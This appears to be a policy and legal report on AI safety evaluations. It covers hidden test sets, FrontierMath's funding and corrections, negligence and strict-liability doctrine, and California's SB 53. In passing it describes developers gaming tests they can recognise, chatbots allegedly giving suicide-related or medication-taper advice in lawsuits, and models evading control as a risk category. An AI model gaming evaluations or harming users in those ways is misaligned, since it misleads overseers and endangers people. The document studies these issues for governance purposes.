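Cruz and Aji haven't yet tried the exam, and they acknowledge several weaknesses. With only a few tasks, the ranking may depend on which skills the organisers chose. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could change it during the exam, so Cruz and Aji would repeat a few questions to see whether the answers change, and report that model's results separately from those of models the organisers run themselves.

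Timing is a bigger problem for safety testing. A company that plans to release a model in March won't want to wait for an exam in October. The organisers also couldn't safely release the questions from a hazardous biology test afterwards. An annual exam would therefore be more useful for comparing companies' refusals than for deciding whether one model is safe to release.

### How each side can keep its secrets

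Secret test questions can leak through the developer's own servers, and the developer has secrets to protect as well. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, meaning that each side needs something the other has reason to hide. The developer wants to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its training methods and the details of its safeguards. The evaluator needs to know exactly which version of the model it is testing, and may need a copy without safeguards. The developer also wants to be sure the evaluator isn't misusing this access. The easiest way to check is to watch what the evaluator does, but that would reveal the test.

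Evaluators usually send prompts through the developer's interface and have to trust the developer not to record them. Some developers offer not to retain data, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether outside evaluators are offered this or could verify it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private one away from company servers. Evaluators can't easily insist on stronger protection, because most outside testing is voluntary and a developer can withdraw.

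| Arrangement | Can the developer see the items? | Can the evaluator see inside the model? | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator uses the developer's interface | Yes, if it records them | No | Normal practice |
| Evaluator runs the model itself | No | Yes | Routine for openly released models |
| A neutral third party runs the test | No | No, but the third party may | Possible now, if both sides trust it |
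| Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a claim without revealing the data behind it | Yes, in the proposed auditing schemes | No | Research |
| Secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that runs the test | No | The structure but not the weights, in one demonstration | Proof of concept for benchmarks only |

Bucknall and colleagues knew of no cryptographic method that could prove a developer wasn't recording an evaluator's prompts. For now, a neutral third party is the most practical option for a test with serious consequences, although the developer would have to give up some control.

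Bucknall and colleagues also question how much of a test's design evaluators should publish. They point to Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the official emissions test from the steering, speed, running time and air pressure, and weakened their pollution controls at other times. The carmaker could do this because it knew the test procedure in detail. An AI developer might not need detection software, since it usually knows when an outside test is under way and controls the model throughout.

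This is a good reason to withhold some of the procedure until the test is over. An evaluator can publish what it measures and how it scores answers without revealing which accounts it will use, when it will start or what text will surround each prompt.

Developers have a reasonable argument for seeing more of how they are tested. After the group now called METR audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more problems if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if the evaluators spend time rediscovering what the company already knows, because that keeps the test independent.

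### FrontierMath's funding

Most FrontierMath questions were kept secret from the public, but OpenAI, which paid for them, had access. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on the benchmark, when other models scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). The public learned of OpenAI's funding only then.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the questions and solutions except for a hidden set of 50. Epoch was still finalising the hidden set when it issued the statement, so it couldn't yet have used those problems to check o3's score. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, but said the contract had not prevented Epoch from telling the mathematicians that the sponsor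 was an AI company.

The comparison with other companies' models was unequal because OpenAI could have studied the test and the other companies couldn't, although none of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Even for the hidden set, Epoch planned to withhold only the solutions from OpenAI. That offers some protection when a problem takes an expert days to solve, though a rich company could pay mathematicians to solve it. It would offer almost none for a refusal test, because a developer needs only the prompts to game it.

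The case is a strong argument against letting a developer own a test that others will use to judge it. A developer can help pay for the test through a fund it doesn't control, and the keeper should publish the funding and access terms before the first score. Epoch has since promised to disclose such agreements in advance.

### Finding errors in questions nobody can see

Outsiders can't report mistakes in questions they haven't seen. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, which implies an original total of 350. By then, the benchmark had been in use for about 19 months.

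*FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on the commercial blog Digital Applied, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly unchanged. That would be reassuring for a league table, but a safety threshold depends on the scores themselves. Suppose correct answers are marked wrong on a fifth of the questions in a test of dangerous knowledge. A model that can answer 70% of the questions would score only 56%, and would seem to be below a 60% danger limit.

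Errors in a test don't always affect models equally. Cruz and Aji cite Vendrow and colleagues (2025), who corrected GSM8k, a public arithmetic test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had given the same number of wrong answers on the original test, but on the corrected one Llama gave eight times as many as Claude. Outside researchers could correct the test because its questions were public.

Publishing test questions doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the errors in them quickly, as SWE-bench Verified showed, but it lets outsiders look. An organization that keeps its questions secret has to replace that scrutiny by paying independent experts to check them before the first test. It should also publish retired questions, unless they are dangerous, and correct past scores when readers find mistakes.

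### Letting a developer contest a failure

A developer that fails a secret test may suspect that the prompts were faulty or the grader too strict, but it can't make that case without seeing either. Banks have had a similar dispute with regulators over the secret models used in stress tests.

Retiring used prompts makes it easier to let developers contest their grades. If the keeper has already retired the 400 prompts because they passed through the developer's servers, it can show them to the developer, with the answers and grades, and lose little further secrecy. Suppose the grader marked six answers as harmful, when the limit for 400 prompts is four. The developer objects to three of them, and an independent panel agrees that two were harmless. That leaves four, so the model passes. The panel should also check a sample of the answers that the grader cleared, since a developer will appeal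 only against mistakes that hurt it.

If the panel finds a faulty prompt or grading rule, the keeper should apply the correction to every model that took the test. For a hazardous test, only the panel might see the questions, and the developer would have to accept the panel's explanation. Showing developers retired prompts also teaches them the style of future ones, so the keeper has to vary the style.

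### What a simulation of hidden test sets found

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, from October 2026, uses a simulated market to compare public tests with secret ones, because nobody can run that experiment on the whole AI industry. The market has six AI companies, 51 customer groups, investors, a regulator and news media, and runs for 40 monthly rounds. Six numbers describe each model's abilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. A benchmark score and a customer group's satisfaction are both roughly weighted averages of these numbers, but with different weights. The researchers measured the gap between each benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark matched best.

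They compared a market in which all 13 benchmarks were public with one in which all were hidden. When language models made the companies' decisions, hiding the benchmarks narrowed the gap on ten and widened it on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs. In 50 runs with simple decision rules instead of language models, the gap typically widened on a fourth as well.

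The gap can widen because the simulation gives each hidden benchmark slightly different weights from its public version. Suppose a public medical test weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, and a model rates 50 for knowledge and 70 for reasoning. The model scores 57. If the hidden version weights knowledge at 45% and reasoning at 55%, the same model scores 61, although it is no more useful to a doctor. When the researchers gave the hidden tests the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared.

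A simulation can show that a result follows from certain assumptions, and which of them it depends on. This one can't show how often real hidden sets differ from public ones, because the researchers chose the weights themselves. The result also depended on other choices. In the runs with simple rules, clinical and legal reasoning stopped widening when the market began with a different mix of benchmarks.

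The simulation also provides little evidence on whether secrecy discourages gaming. In the runs with simple rules, 93–96% of the change in the gap came from scoring the same abilities with different weights, and very little from companies changing what they worked on. This result gives evaluators a reason to check that a hidden set matches the mix of items in the published design. If the refusal test claims to cover all harmful requests but most of its hidden prompts concern weapons, a model that reliably refuses requests about weapons but not about fraud will score better than it should. The keeper can guard against this by publishing the share of hidden prompts in each category.

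## How courts can use published safety criteria in a negligence case

A person injured by an AI system (the plaintiff) can sue its developer for negligence. To win, the plaintiff has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. Published safety criteria matter most for breach, but either side may also use them on the other points.

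Negligence law in the United States comes mostly from state court decisions, so the details vary by state. The plaintiff has to show that each element of the claim is more likely than not to be true. The judge decides whether a duty exists, and the jury usually decides whether the developer breached it.

### The four elements

Suppose a user asks the model in the running example how to make an explosive. The model answers, the user sets off a bomb, and an injured bystander sues the developer.

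| Element | What the bystander must prove | How a published refusal test could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The developer had to take reasonable care to avoid this kind of injury | Its prompts ask about explosives, so the developer knew of the danger |
| Breach | The developer took less care than a reasonable developer would | Whether the developer ran the test, how well, and what it did about the result |
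| Causation | Proper care would probably have prevented the injury | Whether a proper test would have exposed the fault and led to a fix |
| Harm | The law compensates this injury | Hardly at all, because a failed test injures nobody |

A developer owes a duty of care to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, not only its customers, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. The duty covers physical injury and property damage, but it is much narrower for emotional distress and purely financial loss.

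The developer will probably argue that the bomber, not the model, is responsible. Courts usually accept this argument only if the crime was unforeseeable, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI companies' own warnings about misuse make it hard to claim that it was. A safety framework that lists explosives among the risks would have the same effect. But courts have sometimes protected gun manufacturers from liability for misuse that was plainly foreseeable, and they might do the same for AI developers.

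Causation is often harder to prove. If the developer never ran the refusal test, the bystander has to show that running it would have prevented the harm. If the model would have passed with five harmful answers, the developer would probably have sold it anyway and the harm would still have occurred. The developer can also argue that the bomber would have found the same instructions elsewhere. A dangerous-capability test that compares people using the model with people using only a search engine could help settle that.

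### Industry custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

A plaintiff can try to prove breach by showing that other developers run a test the defendant skipped, and the defendant can reply that it followed industry custom. Under the leading case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), custom is good evidence of reasonable care but doesn't settle the question.

In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. A gale caught them off the New Jersey coast, and each tug lost a barge and its cargo. Radio stations had broadcast forecasts of rising winds, and four other tows on the same route had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The masters of the two tugs hadn't heard the forecasts. The only radios on board were the masters' own sets, which didn't work, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them.

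The cargo owners sued the barge company, which sued the tugs' owner. The trial judge held that the tugs were unfit for the voyage because they lacked working radios. On appeal, the main question was whether it mattered that most tug companies didn't supply radios either. Judge Learned Hand found that only one line did, but he still ruled against the owner because a suitable radio cost little, worked reliably if maintained, and gave the barges a great deal of protection. He wrote that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He added that when some companies already use a device, a court can say that they are right and the others are too slack.

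The case was strictly about whether the tugs were seaworthy, but US courts apply its reasoning to negligence generally. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as authority that custom can't override reasonable practice.

Under this case, an AI developer has a weak defence if it argues that nobody else runs a test that is cheap, available and useful. In early 2025, few companies reported test results from both before and after adding safeguards, but a court could still have found a company careless for testing only the finished product. Publication matters because it lets a developer run the test itself, much as the tug masters could have listened to a public broadcast. If the evaluator keeps the test set hidden, the developer can't run it, although a court could ask why the developer didn't submit its model to the evaluator.

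English law gives more weight to professional practice. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. The hospital hadn't given him a muscle relaxant or restrained him, and doctors disagreed about whether it should have. The judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, and the jury found for the hospital. Since *Bolitho* (1997), courts can reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, but they rarely do.

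If the *Bolam* test applied to AI developers, a company could defend a light testing programme by finding responsible experts who would have done the same, even if other experts would have tested more. It isn't settled whether English courts would treat AI developers as they treat doctors. US courts have also traditionally deferred to custom in medical cases, and a few American scholars want a similar professional standard for AI developers. In a field this young, that would let developers largely set their own standard.

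### Voluntary standards and expert witnesses

A court can also consider a voluntary written standard. Typically an expert witness tells the jury that careful developers follow the standard and explains where the defendant departed from it. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards therefore already carry legal force in the United States, and their main example is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

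According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat failure to follow safety-related industry standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Even a voluntary standard can therefore matter in court.

A jury doesn't have to accept a published standard. It may decide that the standard is too strict, too lenient or unsuited to the product, and *The T.J. Hooper* supports a plaintiff who argues that it is too lenient. A general standard may also leave the main dispute unresolved. An expert could use NIST's framework to argue that a developer should have measured a risk before release, but the jury couldn't use it to decide whether 0.5% or 1.2% harmful answers was acceptable. A published test with a pass mark and supporting evidence would be much more useful, if the expert could show that careful developers accept it.

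Plaintiffs may struggle to find an independent expert. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, points out that many leading independent testers used to work for the large AI companies. Some probably still own shares in them, and testing organisations depend on the companies for access to models. Published methods reduce this problem a little, because an academic who has never worked with the defendant can study them.

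### Breaking a safety law

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, violating a safety rule set by statute can itself prove breach. The statute must be intended to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred.

Suppose a state required every developer to run the refusal test and barred the release of any model that gave harmful answers to more than 1% of the prompts. A developer releases a model that scored 1.2%, and the bystander is among the people the law was meant to protect. In many states the jury wouldn't need to consider whether 1% was a sensible limit, because the legislature would already have decided that. Other states treat the violation only as evidence of negligence, or let the developer offer an excuse. The bystander would still have to prove causation, which might be difficult if a model that scored 0.9% would have answered the same request.

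Compliance with the law helps a developer's defense less than a violation would help the plaintiff's case. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that unless a statute says otherwise, courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care. A developer that complied with a score of 0.9% could still lose if the jury thought it should also have tested for jailbreaks.

A company's own safety framework isn't a statute, so violating it isn't negligence per se. Some states now require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, which complicates that conclusion. Later sections cover these laws and California's rule on audits as evidence.

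### What the developer knew

A developer's safety documents can show that it knew about a danger, or that it knew how to prevent one with little effort. In the earlier example, where a developer fixed only the 12 prompts its model had failed, the test record shows that the developer knew the safeguard was faulty. If the developer also noted that a broader fix would take two engineers a week, the plaintiff has evidence of how much work proper care would have required.

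Test results can also help the defence. A developer that used fresh prompts, looked for jailbreaks and fixed the problems it found can show the jury a record of careful work, even though the model later caused harm.

Courts usually admit a company's internal rules as evidence, but those rules don't automatically set the legal standard of care, because a careful company may aim higher than the law requires. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts examine an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. A system's safeguards show what its developer chose to build, but a court still needs to compare them with something outside the company to judge whether they were enough.

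Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a fix made after an injury to prove negligence. The judge may admit the fix for another purpose, such as showing that it was feasible if the developer disputes that. A safer model released after the injury is therefore weaker evidence than a document showing what the developer knew before it.

### Lawsuits that cite developers' documents and tests

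Ramakrishnan lists 12 suits as examples of early litigation over general-purpose AI models, with a ruling in only one, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In several other cases, including some filed since, plaintiffs cite a company's rules, testing or technical abilities to argue that it could have prevented a death.

| Case | What the plaintiffs say about the developer's knowledge or testing | Outcome so far |
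|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | The company knew its chatbot was inherently risky | A federal judge let the negligence claim proceed in 2025; the parties then agreed to settle |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | OpenAI rushed its safety testing | Allegation, filed August 2025 |
| Habib family's suit against OpenAI | OpenAI could flag dangerous conversations but didn't intervene | Allegation, announced October 2026 |
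| Wan family's suit against OpenAI | OpenAI's published rules show it could have built a firm safeguard | Allegation, filed October 2026 |

Megan Garcia sued after her son's suicide, alleging that he had become dependent on a role-playing chatbot. According to Fathom, an AI policy group, the judge allowed the negligence claim to proceed because Garcia alleged that the developers knew of the risk and released the product anyway. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would make a valid claim, so the ruling didn't find the company negligent. Ramakrishnan cites a January 2026 report that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, which would leave the question of negligence undecided.

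*Raine* comes closest to a dispute about an evaluation. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into a week and tested the model mostly with single prompts, although their son talked to it at length. The refusal test in the running example has the same weakness, since it sends each prompt once. If a jury accepted the parents' argument, a good score on such a test would be poor evidence that the developer took care with a product people use in long conversations.

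The Wan case relies on a published document instead. Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died in February 2026 after gradually stopping her medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT gave her a 25-day schedule for doing so. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for how its models should behave. The Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users can't override, but gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. The family argues that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and should have applied one to prescription drugs.

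This is a clever use of the document, but it shows only that OpenAI could tell a model to treat a rule as absolute. The model might not have obeyed, and refusing all questions about medication might not be better for patients overall. OpenAI could argue that many people benefit from asking about side effects, whereas few urgently need the full text of a novel.

Causation is also in dispute. Wan's recorded cause of death was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The medical findings don't establish that ChatGPT caused her death, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026). OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model involved is no longer available. No court had ruled on the allegations when City News Service published *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026).

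The Habib family sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 15-year-old son. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that they want the company to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party has verified that it is safe. A court that ordered this would have to decide what test counts as verification.

There is no clear example yet of a court treating an AI safety evaluation as the standard of care. *Garcia* concerned what the developer allegedly knew, and the judge ruled before anyone had presented evidence at trial. Developers and plaintiffs have no established precedent to rely on, though more cases are pending and an unpublished trial-court order could have gone unnoticed.

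### The Hand formula

Fifteen years after the tugboat case, Judge Hand described how to decide whether a precaution is worth taking. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand said that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away, the seriousness of the resulting injury, and the burden of adequate precautions. Omitting a precaution is negligent if:

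B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the probability of that loss. If a precaution reduces the risk without eliminating it, P should be the amount by which it reduces the probability.

Suppose a further safety test would cost $200,000 and lower the chance of a $100 million harm by half a percentage point:

Expected loss avoided = 0.005 × $100,000,000 = $500,000

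The test costs less than the expected loss it prevents, so a developer who omits it is negligent under the formula. The test breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points. If it lowered the risk by only 0.1 points, it would prevent $100,000 in expected losses, half of what it costs, and the developer could reasonably skip it.

The burden includes the cost of delay as well as the tester's bill. If delaying the release by a week for the test cost another $1 million, the total burden would be $1.2 million, and skipping the test would no longer be negligent on these figures. A court might also count what the public loses by waiting for a useful product. Developers would therefore find it hardest to justify skipping cheap tests that fit into the normal release schedule.

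Juries seldom do this arithmetic. The judge usually tells them to decide what a reasonable person would have done, and they weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of preventing it. The formula is still useful because it shows which facts the two sides dispute.

For AI, the probability is usually the least reliable figure. A test prevents harm only if the model has a fault, the fault would have caused an injury, and the test finds the fault in time for the developer to fix it. The table shows invented estimates of these three chances, multiplied together, for the same $100 million harm.

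| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious fault that earlier tests missed | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| Chance that such a fault would cause the harm | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Chance that the test finds it and the developer fixes it | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Reduction in the chance of harm | 0.02 points | 0.5 points | 4 points |
| Expected loss avoided | $20,000 | $500,000 | $4 million |

Two honest experts could choose the first and last columns and reach opposite conclusions about a $200,000 test. A car maker can narrow such estimates with records of millions of similar journeys, but an AI developer often can't. There are no past cases of the worst harms, such as an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, and a new model may behave differently from the last one. Ramakrishnan adds that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer can't easily foresee all the ways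 people might misuse it. Sometimes people discover the best ways to draw out a model's dangerous abilities only after its release.

A test score doesn't supply the missing probability either. If a model gives harmful answers to 0.5% of test prompts, a court still needs to know how many people make such requests, how many act on the answers, and how many would have succeeded without the model. The reliability of the 0.5% figure also depends partly on the number of test prompts (discussed in a later section).

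A jury that knows a disaster happened may overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. A dated record of the developer's estimates and reasons would help correct for this if the developer wrote it before release.

### Ramakrishnan's case for developing negligence law

Ramakrishnan defends negligence because it is general, though many legal scholars think it is a poor fit for AI and want to replace it. Negligence can cover a model that escapes during internal use, weights stolen from a careless company, and open-weight releases. Product liability may not cover these cases, because it depends on the sale or distribution of a product. Negligence also lets a court consider how a model benefits people other than its developer and users, such as patients helped by research the model speeds up.

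Ramakrishnan proposes two changes. The first would extend the duty of care, so that developers must take care not to release models that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. If a carelessly tested AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against the developer under existing law, because there is generally no duty to avoid causing purely financial loss to a stranger. If a faulty security system locks a shopper in a store, the shopper might also have no claim, because there is usually no duty to avoid negligently causing someone's false imprisonment.

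Ramakrishnan bases one of his arguments for this duty on published commitments. Several developers promised the US and other governments that they would guard against dangerous behaviour, and governments may have held back from regulating partly for that reason. He thinks developers shouldn't now be able to deny responsibility for taking the care they promised. He admits that this stretches the usual legal rule, under which the injured person must have relied on the promise.

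The second change would make breach easier to prove. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. Courts could define a malfunction as behaviour that contradicts the developer's specific intentions for the model. A published rulebook such as the Model Spec could then help prove breach as well as show what the company knew, because a model breaking one of its rules could be enough to get the case to a jury.

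The best objection to this second change is that a bad answer from a widely used model is weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose a well-tested model gives harmful answers to only 0.1% of harmful requests, a tenth of the rate the refusal test allows. If it receives a million such requests, it will give about 1,000 harmful answers. Existing law allows a similar inference of negligence from an accident, but only if such accidents usually result from negligence. Under the milder version of Ramakrishnan's proposal, the developer could respond with its test record, and the jury could still find for the developer. Under the stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful, a requirement that would be much harder to justify for rare failures.

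Fathom's broader complaint about negligence is that jurors with no expertise might have to judge, many years later, which tests a developer should have run in a new and confusing field. By then the field may have changed so much that companies learn little from the verdict about what to do next. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, is more optimistic about leaving matters to judges, arguing that legislators can't foresee where a technology is going and that judges can adapt general legal principles case by case. Fathom's objection still has force for evaluations, because developers release new model versions far faster than courts decide cases. Ramakrishnan himself doesn't want to rely on lawsuits alone and also calls for regulation before release.

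Ramakrishnan thinks that an independent commercial testing firm could deserve liability alongside the developer if it grossly failed to test a model for dangerous behaviour. He suggests a narrower duty for such firms than for developers, and possibly complete immunity for non-profit testers.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes, no matter how careful the developer was. The jury doesn't need to consider breach, so it doesn't matter whether the developer ran a particular test or met a published standard.

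US law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Courts could add frontier AI development to the list, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are usually reluctant to expand it. Product liability is strict in some respects and closer to negligence in others, and most states haven't clearly decided whether software counts as a product.

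The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would impose strict liability. It applies only to general-purpose models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and are powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. The harm must involve at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. A developer that releases its model's weights would remain liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

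The institute's main argument is that victims can't prove negligence when only the company has the evidence. A plaintiff can ask a court to order the company to hand over documents, but needs money and expertise to work out what to request and to interpret what comes back. Strict liability removes that problem. It also encourages developers to look for safety measures that aren't in any standard and that no jury has considered yet.

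Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability could discourage developers from offering useful models. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack. Making the developer pay for the novice's crimes would penalise good teaching. This objection is strong against strict liability for every harm but weaker against the institute's bill, because a single theft would fall far below the bill's thresholds.

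A better objection to the bill is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $3 billion faces a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. A $20 million programme of tests and fixes would halve that chance and save $50 million in expected harm, so it is worth doing. The table shows the developer's expected costs, assuming that it can lose at most $3 billion and that a careful developer pays no damages under a negligence rule.

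| Rule | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 1% × $3 billion = $30 million | $20 million + 0.5% × $3 billion = $35 million |
| Negligence, if victims can always prove it | 1% × $3 billion = $30 million | $20 million |

Under strict liability, this developer saves money by skipping the programme, while under negligence it has a financial reason to run it. But that reason exists only if victims can prove negligence often enough, which in this example means more than two-thirds of the time. If they could prove it only half the time, skipping the programme would cost the developer $15 million under negligence, and it would have no financial reason to test under either rule. Published criteria and test records make careless testing easier to prove, so they affect how well negligence protects the public.

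Evaluations would still matter under the institute's bill, although not as proof of care. A dangerous-capability test could help show that a model was powerful enough for the law to cover, or that it gave an attacker help that wasn't available elsewhere. It could also show that a catastrophe was foreseeable when the developer released the model's weights.

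## Laws that make developers publish safety criteria and keep to them

A company that departs from a voluntary safety framework has usually broken only its own rules. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but it lets them write the criteria. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), SB 53 was the first state bill aimed at potentially catastrophic AI risks to become law.

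Suppose a developer covered by SB 53 promises in its framework not to release any model that gives harmful answers to more than 1% of the prompts in the refusal test. The law doesn't require that limit, but releasing a model that scored 1.2% would still be a violation, and so would knowingly telling the public that the model met the limit. A competitor that chose a 2% limit could lawfully release the same model.

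In its findings, the legislature notes that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, but no operative section of SB 53 requires due care. The law penalises a developer for failing to keep its safety commitments, but it does not penalise a developer for committing to too little.

### Who and what SB 53 covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws, reproduces the statute. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used for any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

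| Rule | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about compliance with the framework | No | Yes |
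| Pay civil penalties for violations | No | Yes |

The last row is odd. Smaller developers have several duties, but the penalty section names only large ones.

The law also covers a narrow set of harms. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

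- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The statute excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form.

This definition excludes the bystander's injury in the earlier negligence example, because the home-made bomb was a conventional explosive and hurt one person. It also excludes the deaths in *Raine* and the Wan case. A refusal test about fraud or self-harm could matter a great deal in those lawsuits yet have no place in an SB 53 framework. The rest of this discussion therefore assumes that the 1,000 prompts all ask for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

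### What developers must publish and what they may withhold

The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. The most important for evaluations are the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, its use of outside testers, and how it reviews test results before release. The framework must also cover the security of model weights, internal governance, incident response and the risks of using models inside the company. The statute doesn't set the thresholds. It also doesn't clearly require outside testing, since a developer only has to describe its approach.

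SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far any outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps the developer took under its framework. A system card can serve as this report. Because the law requires only summaries, a developer can comply without releasing any prompts, answer keys or transcripts, and evaluators can still keep a hidden test set.

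Companies report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, on their assessments of models they use internally. These reports are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

A developer may redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years. If a developer redacted the 1% limit, readers couldn't check compliance, but the attorney general could seek the unredacted text.

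Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This leaves a possible loophole. Suppose the published limit is 1% and the model scores 1.2%. On Monday the developer raises the limit to 1.5%, on Tuesday it releases the model, and three weeks later it publishes the new framework with its reasons. The developer would argue that it followed the framework in force on Tuesday and met the deadline. The attorney general could reply that the duty is to comply with a published framework, and the published limit on Tuesday was still 1%. The text doesn't clearly settle the point. The report due at release would have to summarise the test result, though, so outsiders might notice that it exceeded the published limit.

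### False statements, penalties and who may sue

The ban on materially false or misleading statements doesn't apply to statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. But this exception doesn't cover breaking the framework itself. If a developer honestly and reasonably misread its own 1% rule and released the model, the exception could cover its claim of compliance, but not the release.

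Penalties depend on severity, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The statute doesn't define how to count violations, so it is unclear whether keeping a non-compliant model available for 30 days is one violation or 30.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the act gives private parties no right to sue over non-compliance. An injured person might still cite a violation as proof of breach in a negligence case.

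Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a violation or a specific and substantial danger. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the retaliation. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. These protections matter because outsiders often can't see a violation. If a company tested its model twice and reported only the better score, an employee might be the only person who could tell the state.

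### New York and Illinois

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), credits SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | In effect since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Audits begin in 2028 |
| Publication | Framework, and summaries of risk assessments | Much the same | At least summaries of risk assessments |
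| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Check the enacted text |
| Private lawsuits | Only by whistleblowers, over retaliation | None under the act | Check the enacted text |

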